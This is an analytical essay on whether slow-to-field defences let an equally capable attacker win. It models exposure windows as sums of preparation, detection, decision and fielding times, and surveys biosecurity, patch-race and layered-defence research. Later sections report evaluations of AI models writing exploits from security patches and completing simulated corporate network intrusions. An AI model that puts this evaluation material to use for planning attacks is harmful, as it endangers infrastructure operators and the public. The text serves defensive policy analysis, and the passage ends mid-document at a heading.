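# Can slow defenses let an equal attacker win? Estimating the gap between attack and defense

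## The claim that slow defenses can matter more than a capability lead

Some defenses take much longer to put in place than others. A programmer can sometimes write a fix for a software flaw in a few hours. When the flaw is in a physical part inside thousands of machines, manufacturing, shipping and fitting new parts can take years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how states should handle advanced AI, gives a related example from the power grid. Hackers who forced digital thermostats to switch on and off every few minutes could cause surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace.

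According to one argument about AI and conflict, this difference in speed means that an attacker who can prepare quickly can defeat an equally capable defender who can only respond slowly. If that is right, the delay in the defense can matter more than who has the better technology. A field where this happens is one kind of offense-dominant domain, meaning a field in which attacking is cheaper, easier or faster than defending. The usual candidates are biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

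The argument bears on a current dispute over open-weights models, which are AI models whose parameters anyone can download and run. A common reply to fears about AI-assisted attacks is that defenders will have the same AI. In July 2026 many technology companies signed a letter in favor of open-weights models. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, responded on the company's website that he thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

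### Cost ratios leave out time

Scholars of international relations call the relative advantage of attackers and defenders the offense-defense balance, and they have usually measured it in money. Robert Jervis asked in 1978 whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on offensive forces. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance in 1998 as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces, so a high ratio favors the defender. A familiar rule of thumb, based on numbers of soldiers, is that a ground invasion needs three attackers for every defender, though *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that attackers do not always need so many.

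The ratio can change even within one domain. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), about cyberattacks on organizations that lag in security, cites a finding that extra investment tends to help the attacker when overall spending is low and the defender when it is high. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) also loosen the definition in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, comparing how easy offensive and defensive uses of AI are to develop and deploy, how effective they are, and how they affect society. They add that one AI system can favor offense in one domain and defense in another.

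None of these measures accounts for time. Suppose an attack costs $10 million and the defense that stops it costs $5 million. The ratio of attack cost to defense cost is 2, which favors the defender, regardless of how long each side takes to prepare. Now suppose both sides start on the same day and the attacker needs 30 days. If the defender needs 10 days, the defense is ready 20 days before the attack. If the defender needs 300 days, the attack meets no defense for 270 days.

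One could try to fix the ratio by counting only defenses that arrive on time, so that it includes the cost of speeding them up. This works where money can buy speed, for instance through a second factory or a night shift, but not where no amount of money is enough, as when a vaccine trial has to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond. In that case, a planner can tell from the ratio that the defense will be late but not by how much, and the damage depends on the length of the delay.

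Timing the contest between attacker and defender means dividing it into periods. The table gives the terms and illustrates them with an imagined attack on the electronic controllers that run water plants.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation time (A) | Time from when an attack becomes feasible for the attacker to its launch | The attacker finds a flaw in the controllers and builds a way to exploit it |
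| Detection delay (D) | Time from launch until the defender recognizes that an attack is under way | Operators mistake the failures for ordinary faults |
| Decision delay (C) | Time from recognition, or from credible warning, until those in charge order a response | Owners and regulators argue over who should pay for a recall |
| Fielding time (L) | Time from that order until the defense protects enough of its targets | Engineers design and test a new controller, factories make it, crews install it |
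| Exposure window (X) | Time during which the attack does harm and no adequate defense is in place | Plants go on failing until enough of them have the new part |
| Attack-defense gap | Time needed to field a defense minus time needed to prepare the attack, when both sides start together | Two years for new controllers minus one month for the attack |
| Capability lead (T) | How much earlier, in calendar time, the defender has a capability than the attacker | The defender's AI could find the flaw three months before the attacker's could |

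The new controller is a countermeasure, meaning anything that stops or limits a particular attack, such as a vaccine, a patch or a replacement part.

A capability lead and an attack-defense gap are both lengths of time, so one can compare them directly. Suppose the defender who needs 300 days against an attacker who needs 30 has a lead of 90 days. Even if work on the defense begins on the first day of the lead, the defense arrives 180 days after the attack, so a delay can matter more than a lead. This calculation favors the defender because it assumes that the defender spends the lead on the right countermeasure. Nobody can start on a vaccine for a specific pathogen without knowing which pathogen to expect.

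### Why victory is thought to need a large lead

The argument is about whether an attacker can defeat its rivals, not just harm them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a position strong enough to achieve complete domination over all rivals. An attack could kill a great many people and still fall short of this if it left the attacker facing an intact army or a coalition of angry neighbors.

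Bostrom argued that the chance of such an advantage depends on how far the leading AI project is ahead of the next one. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, the leader would probably have no close rival, whereas over decades several projects would probably reach that level at about the same time.

Later writers reason similarly. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "strategic monopoly" for one state's complete dominance, and distinguish it from a lesser dominance that leaves nuclear deterrence intact. They suggest that a state might gain such a monopoly if it alone had superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they compare its position to that of the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. In the 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines one country's military controlling an AI equal to a nation of geniuses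 while other countries have nothing equivalent. He finds it hard to see how the other countries could defend themselves and likens the contest to a war between humans and mice.

According to the argument from slow defenses, capability parity, where both sides have equally able AI systems and equal skill, need not produce a stalemate. Expecting a stalemate is reasonable, because a rival with equally able AI can work out what the attacker is doing, build the same weapons and hit back.

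### The argument in premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows. Each step needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Some attacks, if no defense arrives in time, would give the attacker a decisive strategic advantage. Testing this takes two estimates: how much damage each day without a defense does, and whether a state with that much damage could still resist or retaliate.
2. The defenses against those attacks take longer to field than the attacks take to prepare. Past cases are the test here. They show how long attackers have needed, how long attacks have gone unnoticed, how long institutions have taken to decide, and how long vaccines, patches and replacement equipment have taken to reach their targets.
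3. Equal capability does not remove that difference. To test this, one has to divide every delay into a cognitive part, which more or faster thinking would remove, and a physical part, which it would not.
4. Therefore an attacker no more capable than the defender can win. For any given domain, this conclusion is only as good as the weakest of the estimates behind it.

How much AI can speed up a task depends on how much of the task is thinking and how much is physical work. The speed-up factor k is how many times faster AI makes the thinking. If k is 10, sixty days of design work take six, but sixty days of waiting for concrete to cure still take sixty. At parity, both sides have the same k, but their tasks may involve different proportions of thinking and waiting. If the defender's task involves more waiting, the defender falls behind even with equal AI.

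The argument also requires a single attack to be both quick and devastating. A quick attack with a slow remedy may be only a nuisance, and a devastating attack may take so long to prepare that the defense is ready first. Examples of each don't show that one attack can be both.

Saying that the two sides "start together" also assumes that the defender has not prepared in advance. A defender who has stockpiled masks or stored spare transformers for the power grid began years earlier. Such general precautions do not depend on knowing the attack in advance, so they can close a gap that a countermeasure designed for a specific attack could not.

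The number of domains also matters. If an attacker can win by succeeding in one domain, the defender has to defend all of them, and excellent computer security will not save a country that has no defense against a pathogen. Layers of defense help only where the attacker must get through several of them. Whether success in one domain is enough depends on what the damaged side can still do.

If an attacker can prepare a winning attack in a month, a defender with equal capabilities can too. The advantage then belongs to whoever strikes first, but a victim able to strike back with the same weapon might deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

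### What supports the premises, and what does not

The claim that defenses lag has the most support in biology. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that cures and other defenses against engineered pathogens are complex and slow to develop, and would lag behind the creation and use of new threats. Because pathogens copy themselves, the damage also grows while defenses are being developed. Amodei puts more weight on organization. He writes that a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to arrange detection, vaccination and treatment across large numbers of people, and much of the harm comes before they can. On his account, part of the delay is outside the laboratory, so an estimate of the gap has to include time that faster vaccine design would not save.

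*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarizes an August 2025 report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that reaches a similar conclusion. They identify five asymmetries between attack and defense in biology, four of which favor the attacker. One of the four is speed, because pathogens multiply exponentially while a vaccine must be discovered, tested, approved and manufactured.

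Amodei's statement for Anthropic in July 2026 comes closest to giving the size of the gap. He worries that sufficiently capable AI models could quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials. He calls the defense a "multi-year operational task in the best case" and compares it to Operation Warp Speed, the American government's program to speed COVID-19 vaccines into use. He gives the defense a timescale of years but says only that an attacker could work "quickly", so the gap can't be calculated from his statement. Amodei says that testing models before release should settle such questions.

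Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give the earliest statement here of the premise that equal capability would not help, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. As training AI gets cheaper, they argue, more actors can reach any given level of performance, while the biggest spenders move further ahead and discover new capabilities first. The leaders might use that head start for defense, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that in some domains superior models may not be enough. For example, a very capable AI model for predicting protein structures may still not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone made with a somewhat weaker model.

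The example goes further than the argument requires, because if a better model cannot find the cure, an equal one is unlikely to. Pilz and colleagues also describe a slightly different problem, a cure that is hard to find, whereas the argument from slow defenses applies even when the cure is known but difficult to make and deliver. They offer the example as a possibility and cite no experiment for it. Their related point that extra performance eventually adds little in some fields may be more useful. In those fields the leader has little advantage, so the result depends on whether the capability itself favors attack.

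The balance between attack and defense is much less clear outside biology. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find it uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in cyberspace, because both can use a tool that finds flaws. On biosecurity, they cite one study that suggests offense currently has the advantage and that AI may increase it, so their uncertainty about computer security does not apply equally to pathogens.

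An October 2025 update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), shows why the cyber case is hard to judge. Defenders now sometimes have only days to deal with a software flaw after it is disclosed. But an attacker often has to take several steps to complete an attack, and the defender may notice any of them. Amodei thinks there is at least some hope that cyber defense can keep up, given proper investment.

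The premise with the least support is that a quick attack would bring victory. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss lagging defenses under the heading of terrorism, and conclude that states should keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Among rival great powers, they expect each to hold the others back by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. Amodei likewise raises the biological asymmetry when writing about individuals and small groups who want to kill, and treats domination of other countries separately, as a result of an advantage in AI. Causing mass death achieves a terrorist's goal but does not give a state rule over its rivals, and neither work argues that a fast attack by an equal would achieve that.

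## Writing the gap as a sum of times

How long an attack goes without an effective defense depends on when the defender starts work. A defender may start as soon as the attack becomes possible, or only after noticing that it has begun. The attacker's preparation time matters only in the first case.

### When both sides start together

Suppose a new AI model can find flaws in the controllers that run water plants, and both the attacker and the plants' owners know it. Count the days from the moment the attacker has the capability. The launch comes on day A. The defender had the capability T days earlier, took C days to order a response and L days to field it, so the defense is ready on day C + L − T. The exposure window runs from the launch until that day:

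X = C + L − A − T

Detection delay does not appear, because the owners don't have to see an attack to start work.

If the sum is negative, the defense is ready before the attack and the window is zero. This matters when the estimates are uncertain. Suppose the defense is equally likely to be 100 days early or 100 days late. The average delay is zero, but the expected window is 50 days, because being early in one case does not undo the harm in the other.

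Each day of lead offsets one day of delay, so the defender needs a lead of C + L − A to close the window. The defender who needs 300 days against an attacker who needs 30 must have a lead of 270 days, or 330 if officials take 60 days to decide. Cutting a month from the decision shortens the window as much as adding a month of lead.

The formula assumes that the defender works throughout the lead. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which analyzes when developers should release open-weights AI, considers giving selected defenders early access to a model. In its analysis, early access is useful only if those defenders finish deploying their protection before the model's public release and before adversaries obtain it independently. This test is stricter than the formula's because it counts no preparation time for the attacker.

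The race to patch a disclosed software flaw is the clearest real case of a simultaneous start. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) measure time from the flaw's disclosure. Attackers try to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, while defenders write a patch and install it. Installation can't begin until the patch exists, so the two delays are added. They find that even eliminating the time spent writing patches would change the result fairly little, because installing them takes much longer.

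They also treat each delay as a range of possible values. When one delay follows another, the total is rarely very short, because at least one of them is likely to be long. An estimate that assumes the best case for every step will therefore usually be too optimistic.

### When the attack comes as a surprise

If the defender learns of the attack only after launch, nothing useful happens until someone recognizes it. The window is then

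X = D + C + L

The sum does not include the attacker's preparation time, so an attacker who prepared in secret for ten years leaves the defender exposed for as long as one who prepared for a month. People who compare "time to attack" with "time to defend" are therefore assuming that both sides start at the same time. A slow attacker gives the defender extra time only if the defender knows what is coming.

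Building security uses the same reasoning. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, an American military handbook, adds up the time an intruder needs to get past each barrier, starting from the first point of detection, and says the total should equal the guards' response time. An hour spent climbing a wall outside the first sensor doesn't count, because no guard is on the way yet.

Schwartau, a writer on computer security, applied this idea to networks under the name Time Based Security. A system is secure if its barriers hold for longer than detection and reaction combined. If the barriers offer no protection, exposure equals detection time plus reaction time. In his example, thieves smash a jeweler's window, an alarm registers it within one second, and the police arrive two minutes later, so the thieves have 121 seconds. His reaction time includes both the decision delay and the fielding time. If barriers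 hold for a while after launch, exposure is shorter by that amount.

Fast detection helps little if a later step is slow. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) describes how a co-pilot hijacked an Ethiopian Airlines flight in February 2014. He told ground control that he was taking the plane to Geneva, so there was hardly any detection delay. The plane landed at 6:02 a.m. without an escort because the Swiss Air Force did not operate before 8 a.m.

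A capability lead does not appear in the formula for a surprise attack either. Suppose the defender's AI could have designed a new water-plant controller 90 days before the attacker's AI could find the flaw, but nobody asked it to. Then the lead makes no difference. The defender could have used those 90 days for work that does not depend on knowing the attack, such as preparing a factory to make replacement controllers. If that work would otherwise have delayed the response, L falls from 300 days to 210. Installing better sensors could also shorten D.

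Many cases fall between a simultaneous start and a surprise attack. If credible warning comes W days before launch, the window is C + L − W, or zero if that is negative. W is A + T for a simultaneous start and −D for a surprise attack, because the defender learns of a surprise attack D days after launch. Anyone judging a domain can therefore begin by asking when the defender would know enough to start work on the right countermeasure.

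### What happens when AI speeds up both sides

The speed-up factor k applies only to the cognitive parts of preparation and fielding, so equal acceleration can widen or narrow the window.

In a hypothetical case, an attack needs 120 days of preparation (80 cognitive, 40 physical) and the defense takes 300 days to field (60 cognitive, 240 physical). If the decision delay and the lead are both zero, the window without AI is 300 − 120 = 180 days. If AI makes both sides think ten times faster, preparation takes 8 + 40 = 48 days and fielding takes 6 + 240 = 246 days, so the window grows to 198 days. The last column of the table gives the window for the same defense against a surprise attack that the defender detects at once.

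| Speed-up factor (k) | Preparation time (days) | Fielding time (days) | Window with a simultaneous start (days) | Window after a surprise attack (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 300 | 180 | 300 |
| 10 | 48 | 246 | 198 | 246 |
| Unlimited | 40 | 240 | 200 | 240 |

When both sides start at the same time, accelerating their thinking equally widens the window because the attacker has more thinking time to save. At k = 10, the attacker saves 72 days and the defender saves 54, so the window grows by 18 days. After a surprise attack, equal acceleration shortens the window because the attacker's savings no longer matter. Equal AI therefore lengthens the defender's exposure only if the defender starts early enough for preparation time to count.

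With C and T at zero, the general formula for a simultaneous start is

X = (physical part of L − physical part of A) + (cognitive part of L − cognitive part of A) / k

As k grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, leaving the difference between the physical parts. AI will not necessarily widen the window just because the defender's physical part is larger. If fielding took 100 cognitive days instead of 60, AI would shrink the window from 220 days to 202 at k = 10, which is still long but slightly better for the defender.

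The formula also shows that better AI may help the defender only a little. Suppose the attacker in the original example has k = 10 and the defender's AI does all its thinking instantly. Fielding still takes 240 days and preparation 48, which leaves a window of 192 days, six days shorter than it would be without the defender's advantage in thinking speed.

The result reverses when the attacker has more physical work than the defender. An attacker might need a fleet of drones that takes 20 days to design and 200 to build. The defender can jam them with software that takes 180 days to write and 100 to load onto existing transmitters. Without AI, the defense is ready 60 days after the attack. At k = 10, the attacker needs 202 days and the defender 118, so the defense is ready 84 days before the attack and the window is zero. A speed-up of 1.6 would be enough to close the original 60-day window.

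### A fixed lag can start to matter

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argued from history that new technology seldom upsets the balance. He wrote that the cost of computing had fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet no nation had gained a decisive advantage through cyberattacks. A commenter, finm, agreed that nothing obvious favors attackers if both sides speed up equally, but made an exception for fixed lags in defense. The commenter suggested, without being sure, that if defenders always patch flaws after a small fixed delay, that delay might be insignificant for decades and then begin to matter as attacks get faster.

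The arithmetic, at least, is sound. Suppose a patch always takes ten days to install and attackers need 60 days of thinking to write an exploit. The patch is then in place 50 days before the exploit is ready. If thinking becomes ten times faster (k = 10), the exploit takes six days and systems are exposed for four. A long record of stability can't rule this out, because the window of exposure stays at zero until writing the exploit takes less time than installing the patch.

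Some of these lags come from how organizations run their computers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* points out that if users tolerate only one restart a day, defenders may not be able to respond as fast as attackers move. Approval procedures can have the same effect. Meanwhile, attacks have become faster, and Bengio and colleagues say AI is contributing to this, mostly by accelerating or scaling up existing methods.

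Two mathematical models of software flaws seem to give conflicting results when attack and defense speed up equally. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats unpatched flaws as a queue. When AI makes both attack and defense four times faster and new flaws arrive four times as often, events happen faster, but the long-run distribution of the number of open flaws stays the same.

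*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) has a more worrying result, in which doubling the rate at which attackers arrive, along with defenders' rates of discovery and patching, can make the average number of exploits per flaw infinite. In its model, a flaw lasts for the time defenders take to discover it, plus its wait in the queue, plus the time to patch it. Meanwhile, attackers working on the flaw attract others. Before the doubling, the number of attackers on a flaw grows at a net rate of 0.15, below the rates at which defenders discover flaws (0.25) and clear them through patching (0.20), and each flaw suffers 34 exploits on average. After the doubling, attacker growth rises to 0.55, discovery to 0.50 and effective patching to 1.20, so attackers multiply faster than defenders find flaws. Each flaw still suffers a finite number of exploits, but a few stay hidden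 for so long, and attract so many, that the average has no limit.

The models differ in which rates they hold constant. Cosandal and colleagues keep two fixed, the rate at which new flaws arrive and the rate at which each attacker exploits a flaw and leaves. Because attackers do not leave any faster, doubling the rate at which they arrive more than triples their net growth. If the two fixed rates also doubled, every rate in the model would double and the average would stay at 34. It is also somewhat odd to assume that AI brings in attackers faster without helping each of them work faster. Still, the result shows that doubling the speed of attack and defense need not preserve security when other parts of the system do not speed up.

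*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on competitions in which AI agents attacked and defended the same machines under the same conditions. When defending agents had to keep their services running, their success rate did not differ significantly from the rate at which attackers gained initial access. Attacks that needed several steps often did not finish within the 15-minute limit. The agents did not have to take patches through the staged rollouts that real organizations use, so the experiment can't show how much slow fielding would help attackers, but it suggests that attackers have no automatic advantage when defenders can apply a fix at once.

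### Many attacks against layered defenses

The formulas describe one attack and a defense that has yet to arrive, but a company's network usually has several defenses in place and faces a great many attacks. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) models an intruder who must get through a number of layers, such as a password, a firewall and restricted permissions. Each layer need only delay the intruder for a time τ, during which defenders detect and remove intruders at a rate λ.

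Lohn calls the product λτ the defensive speed advantage. At 1, breaking a layer takes as long as the average detection. The chance of getting through one layer undetected is e^(−λτ), and the chance of getting through n layers is e^(−nλτ). If attackers make N independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − e^(−nλτ))^N

Suppose λτ is 1 and there are a million attempts. With ten layers, about one attempt in 22,000 gets through, so a breach is almost certain. With twenty layers, only about one in 485 million does, and the chance of any breach is roughly 0.2 percent. Keeping the chance that low against a trillion attempts would take 34 layers, so 14 extra layers can offset a millionfold increase in attempts.

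Equal acceleration does little harm in this model. If detecting an attacker and breaking a layer both become ten times faster, λτ stays the same. Attackers can then make ten times as many attempts in a given period, but two or three more layers offset that increase. If attackers become ten times faster but detection still depends on a person reading alerts at the old speed, λτ falls to 0.1. About one attempt in seven then gets through twenty layers, and restoring the original protection would take 200 layers. Defenders can also slow attackers down, and Lohn mentions human approval for risky actions, limits on file transfers and account lockouts.

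The model multiplies the chances of passing each layer, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. If one stolen administrator's password opened all twenty layers, they would protect no better than a single layer, which an intruder passes 37 percent of the time when λτ is 1. Lohn does relax another assumption by considering attackers who learn, so that a defense they have broken stays broken until defenders discover the intrusion and repair it. With fifteen defenses that each take about twenty attempts to break, and a 5 percent chance of detection on each attempt, the chance that any of 100,000 attackers succeeds is still below 5 percent.

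Lohn's defenders remove an intruder as soon as they detect one, so the decision delay and the fielding time in the exposure window are both zero. His optimistic result therefore applies to standing defenses and is of little use for judging a threat that requires a new vaccine or a new machine part.

### Adding steps that overlap

A common error in estimating these times is to add up steps that run in parallel. Suppose a vaccine trial takes 200 days, building a factory takes 150, and delivery takes 60 once both are finished. Adding all three gives 410 days. But if construction starts on the same day as the trial, the fielding time is only 260 days, because the factory is finished before the trial ends. The fielding time is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before it.

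The same mistake can distort estimates of the attacker's time. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that hackers can sometimes complete stages of an attack in parallel, though the stages often depend on one another and may recur. Overestimating preparation time makes the attack-defense gap look smaller than it is, while overestimating fielding time makes it look larger.

AI can also change which chain is longest. Suppose engineers spend 100 days designing a part while builders spend 80 days on the factory that will make it. At k = 10 the design takes 10 days, but production still can't start until day 80, so the speed-up saves only 20 days overall. Only the cognitive days on the critical path belong in the formula, and one has to find that path again for each value of k.

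### When delay does not decide the outcome

A long fielding time for a new countermeasure matters little if a general defense is already in place, such as a stockpile of masks or, against many kinds of ransomware, a hospital's working backups. A partial defense may also be enough until the full one arrives. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving cyber defenders better access to AI, notes that changes to a system's configuration or network controls can protect it until someone installs the patch. In these cases, the fielding time to count is that of the quickest defense that protects enough targets.

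Delay also stops mattering when the defender foresees the attack early enough. Replacing every vulnerable controller may take two years, but if the owners start three years before anyone can exploit the flaw, the controllers are never exposed.

Finally, an attack may do harm so slowly that even a long window is tolerable. Suppose saboteurs disable one water pump a day in a country that has 10,000, and crews repair none of them. After a 198-day window, the country has lost about 2 percent of its pumps. If instead one pump failed in the first week and the number of new failures doubled every week, all the pumps would be out of action within 14 weeks, about halfway through the window.

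## Estimating how long an attacker needs to prepare

Attackers don't publish how long they take to prepare, so estimates must come from experiments, the history of weapons programs and investigations after attacks. Most of this evidence covers only one part of the work. For example, even if an AI model writes a working exploit in an hour, the whole attack may still take weeks.

The table divides preparation into six parts and separates the cognitive work in each part from the physical work. Some attacks skip a part, and some parts can overlap.

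| Part of preparation | Cognitive part | Physical part |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Learning how the weapon or the target works, finding a weakness | Practicing skills that people learn only with their hands |
| Access | Working out how to get in | Waiting for an opportunity, moving slowly enough to escape notice |
| Materials | Deciding what to get | Ordering, shipping, setting up a workplace |
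| Testing | Designing tests and explaining failures | Running the tests, which may take seconds for software and weeks for living things |
| Production | Planning the work | Making enough of the weapon (almost no time for software, which copies instantly) |
| Delivery | Choosing targets and timing | Moving people or goods into place |

For a software attack, most entries in the right-hand column are close to zero. Preparing a biological weapon involves physical work in nearly every row, so faster thinking saves a smaller share of the time.

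### A laboratory trial with novices

The best experiment on the hands-on part of biology is a randomized trial of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In the summer of 2025, the participants could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training but no instructions for their five tasks, which together model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence.

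Random assignment gave 76 of them the ordinary internet and 77 the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

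There were smaller signs that AI helped. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. On the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned in advance. Their best estimate was that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI either somewhat reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

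So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The trial measured success within a fixed period, so it gives only a lower bound on preparation time. After eight weeks and up to 156 hours in the laboratory, 94 percent of the participants had not finished the core tasks. The typical novice would need longer than that, even if someone else supplied the laboratory and materials. The participants also never had to combine the tasks into one project.

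Some of the participants' difficulties were cognitive. On the task that depended most on design, the models often gave wrong answers, and participants who used them chose the right materials about as often as those who didn't. Better models could remove that obstacle, but manual skill may be harder to teach by chat. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because beginners learn a technique more easily by watching someone do it.

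The result is too old to apply to current models. The newest ones in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available on August 7 and August 18, 2025, and the trial ended on August 22. The result also doesn't measure how much AI helps experts, who are better at spotting wrong answers and asking precise questions. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. The attacker in the argument from slow defenses is as capable as the defender, so a trial of beginners is more relevant to terrorism by untrained people than to a rival state with its own virologists.

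### Why weapons programs took years

The evidence on trained people is mostly historical. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) concluded that developing biological weapons is difficult, slow and expensive, and that programs rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, regardless of spending. She studied five programs, those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, as listed by Adalja (2015) in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons*.

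The American program ran from 1943 to 1969 and the Soviet one from the 1920s to the early 1990s. These durations overstate the preparation time A, because a government may keep a program going for decades after it has its first usable weapon. Aum Shinrikyo tried for about five years, until the police arrested its leaders in 1995. Its biological attacks failed, so five years understates the time it would have needed.

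Ouagrham-Gormley disputes the common view in threat assessments that the decisive stage of a program is the early one, when it acquires what it needs. If she is right, the materials row of the table should account for relatively little of A, and knowledge, testing and production should account for more.

Ouagrham-Gormley's article, also titled *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argued that success depends on how leaders organize and manage a program and on the social setting in which its scientists work. These factors held back both small and large programs. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of scholarly reviews of the book, describes their effect on the Soviet and American programs. Soviet scientists worked under rigid central plans, shortages and political interference, and came to value correct procedure over results, which they sometimes faked. The American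 program was poorly coordinated, repeatedly reorganized and given low priority.

Much of the skill involved was tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people have trouble writing down. Scientists adapt written protocols to their own laboratories and rarely record the changes, so a protocol usually reaches a new laboratory along with someone who can demonstrate it.

These obstacles slowed the Soviet program, but Eden and colleagues note that it still produced hundreds of tons of biological agents. A patient state can overcome such obstacles, so they are better evidence that an attack takes a long time to prepare than that it is impossible.

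Scholars disagree about whether newer technology removes the obstacles. Eden and colleagues leave the question open for modern gene editing. According to a summary by her university, Ouagrham-Gormley holds that even AI does not overcome the barrier, because new tools create problems that require new expertise to solve (George Mason University, 2024). The trial by Hong and colleagues gives her view mixed support. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a mentor, but far fewer people than expected finished the other two core tasks.

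### From weeks to hours in writing exploits

Preparation time is easier to measure for software. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, uses one private group's records of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits targeted zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no public fix. For 159 of them, Ablon and Bogart could calculate the time from finding the flaw to having a fully working exploit. The median was 22 days. Almost a third took a week or less, 71 percent took no more than 31 days, and 10 percent took more than 90. The shortest took one day and the longest took 955.

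These are calendar times, so they include periods when someone put a half-finished exploit aside. The longest delays came from unreliable exploits, one of which kept working in the laboratory but not on real targets. The times also exclude the search for the flaw, which researchers told Ablon and Bogart usually takes longer than writing the exploit. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the dataset is small and may be unusual.

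By 2026, AI models could do some of this work in hours. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic report by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), tested whether models could use recent security patches to write exploits for the flaws that the patches fix. A patch shows an attacker where the flaw is, and any machine without the patch is still open to attack.

The most capable model tested, Claude Mythos Preview, produced eight working exploits from 18 patches for the Firefox browser. The first took just under an hour, and all eight were ready in roughly 12 hours, counting the fastest of three attempts at each. It also produced eight complete exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, without access to the source code. These cost about $2,000 each. Another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, produced two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows, so a modest lead in capability made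 a large difference at this task.

Dividing 22 days by one hour does not give the speed-up factor k, because the tasks are too different. The group in the RAND study started with flaws that had no public patch, and its records cover only finished exploits. Mythos Preview started with patches that pointed to the flaws, and it still failed to exploit more than half of them. Its Firefox exploits also worked only against one component of the browser running alone, not against the whole browser.

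A fairer comparison is with the time people used to need to turn a patch into an exploit, which Xiao and colleagues put at weeks of expert work. Where Mythos Preview succeeds, it has cut this step from weeks to hours, though this result comes from a developer's test of its own model. Xiao and colleagues add that an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Writing the exploit may no longer be the longest step on the attacker's critical path.

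### Moving through a simulated network

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, covers some of what comes next. The institute used a simulated corporate network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. It estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

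Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which focuses on industrial systems, in three of ten attempts.

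The institute measures the models' effort in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and limits each attempt to 100 million. Its success rates therefore can't be converted directly into days of preparation.

They also come from networks that nobody was defending, where the models started with access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A real intruder may have to work slowly to stay hidden, and faster thinking does not necessarily shorten that delay. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists the time an attack takes among the features of cyber conflict that favor defenders.

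### Six months inside the Ukrainian grid

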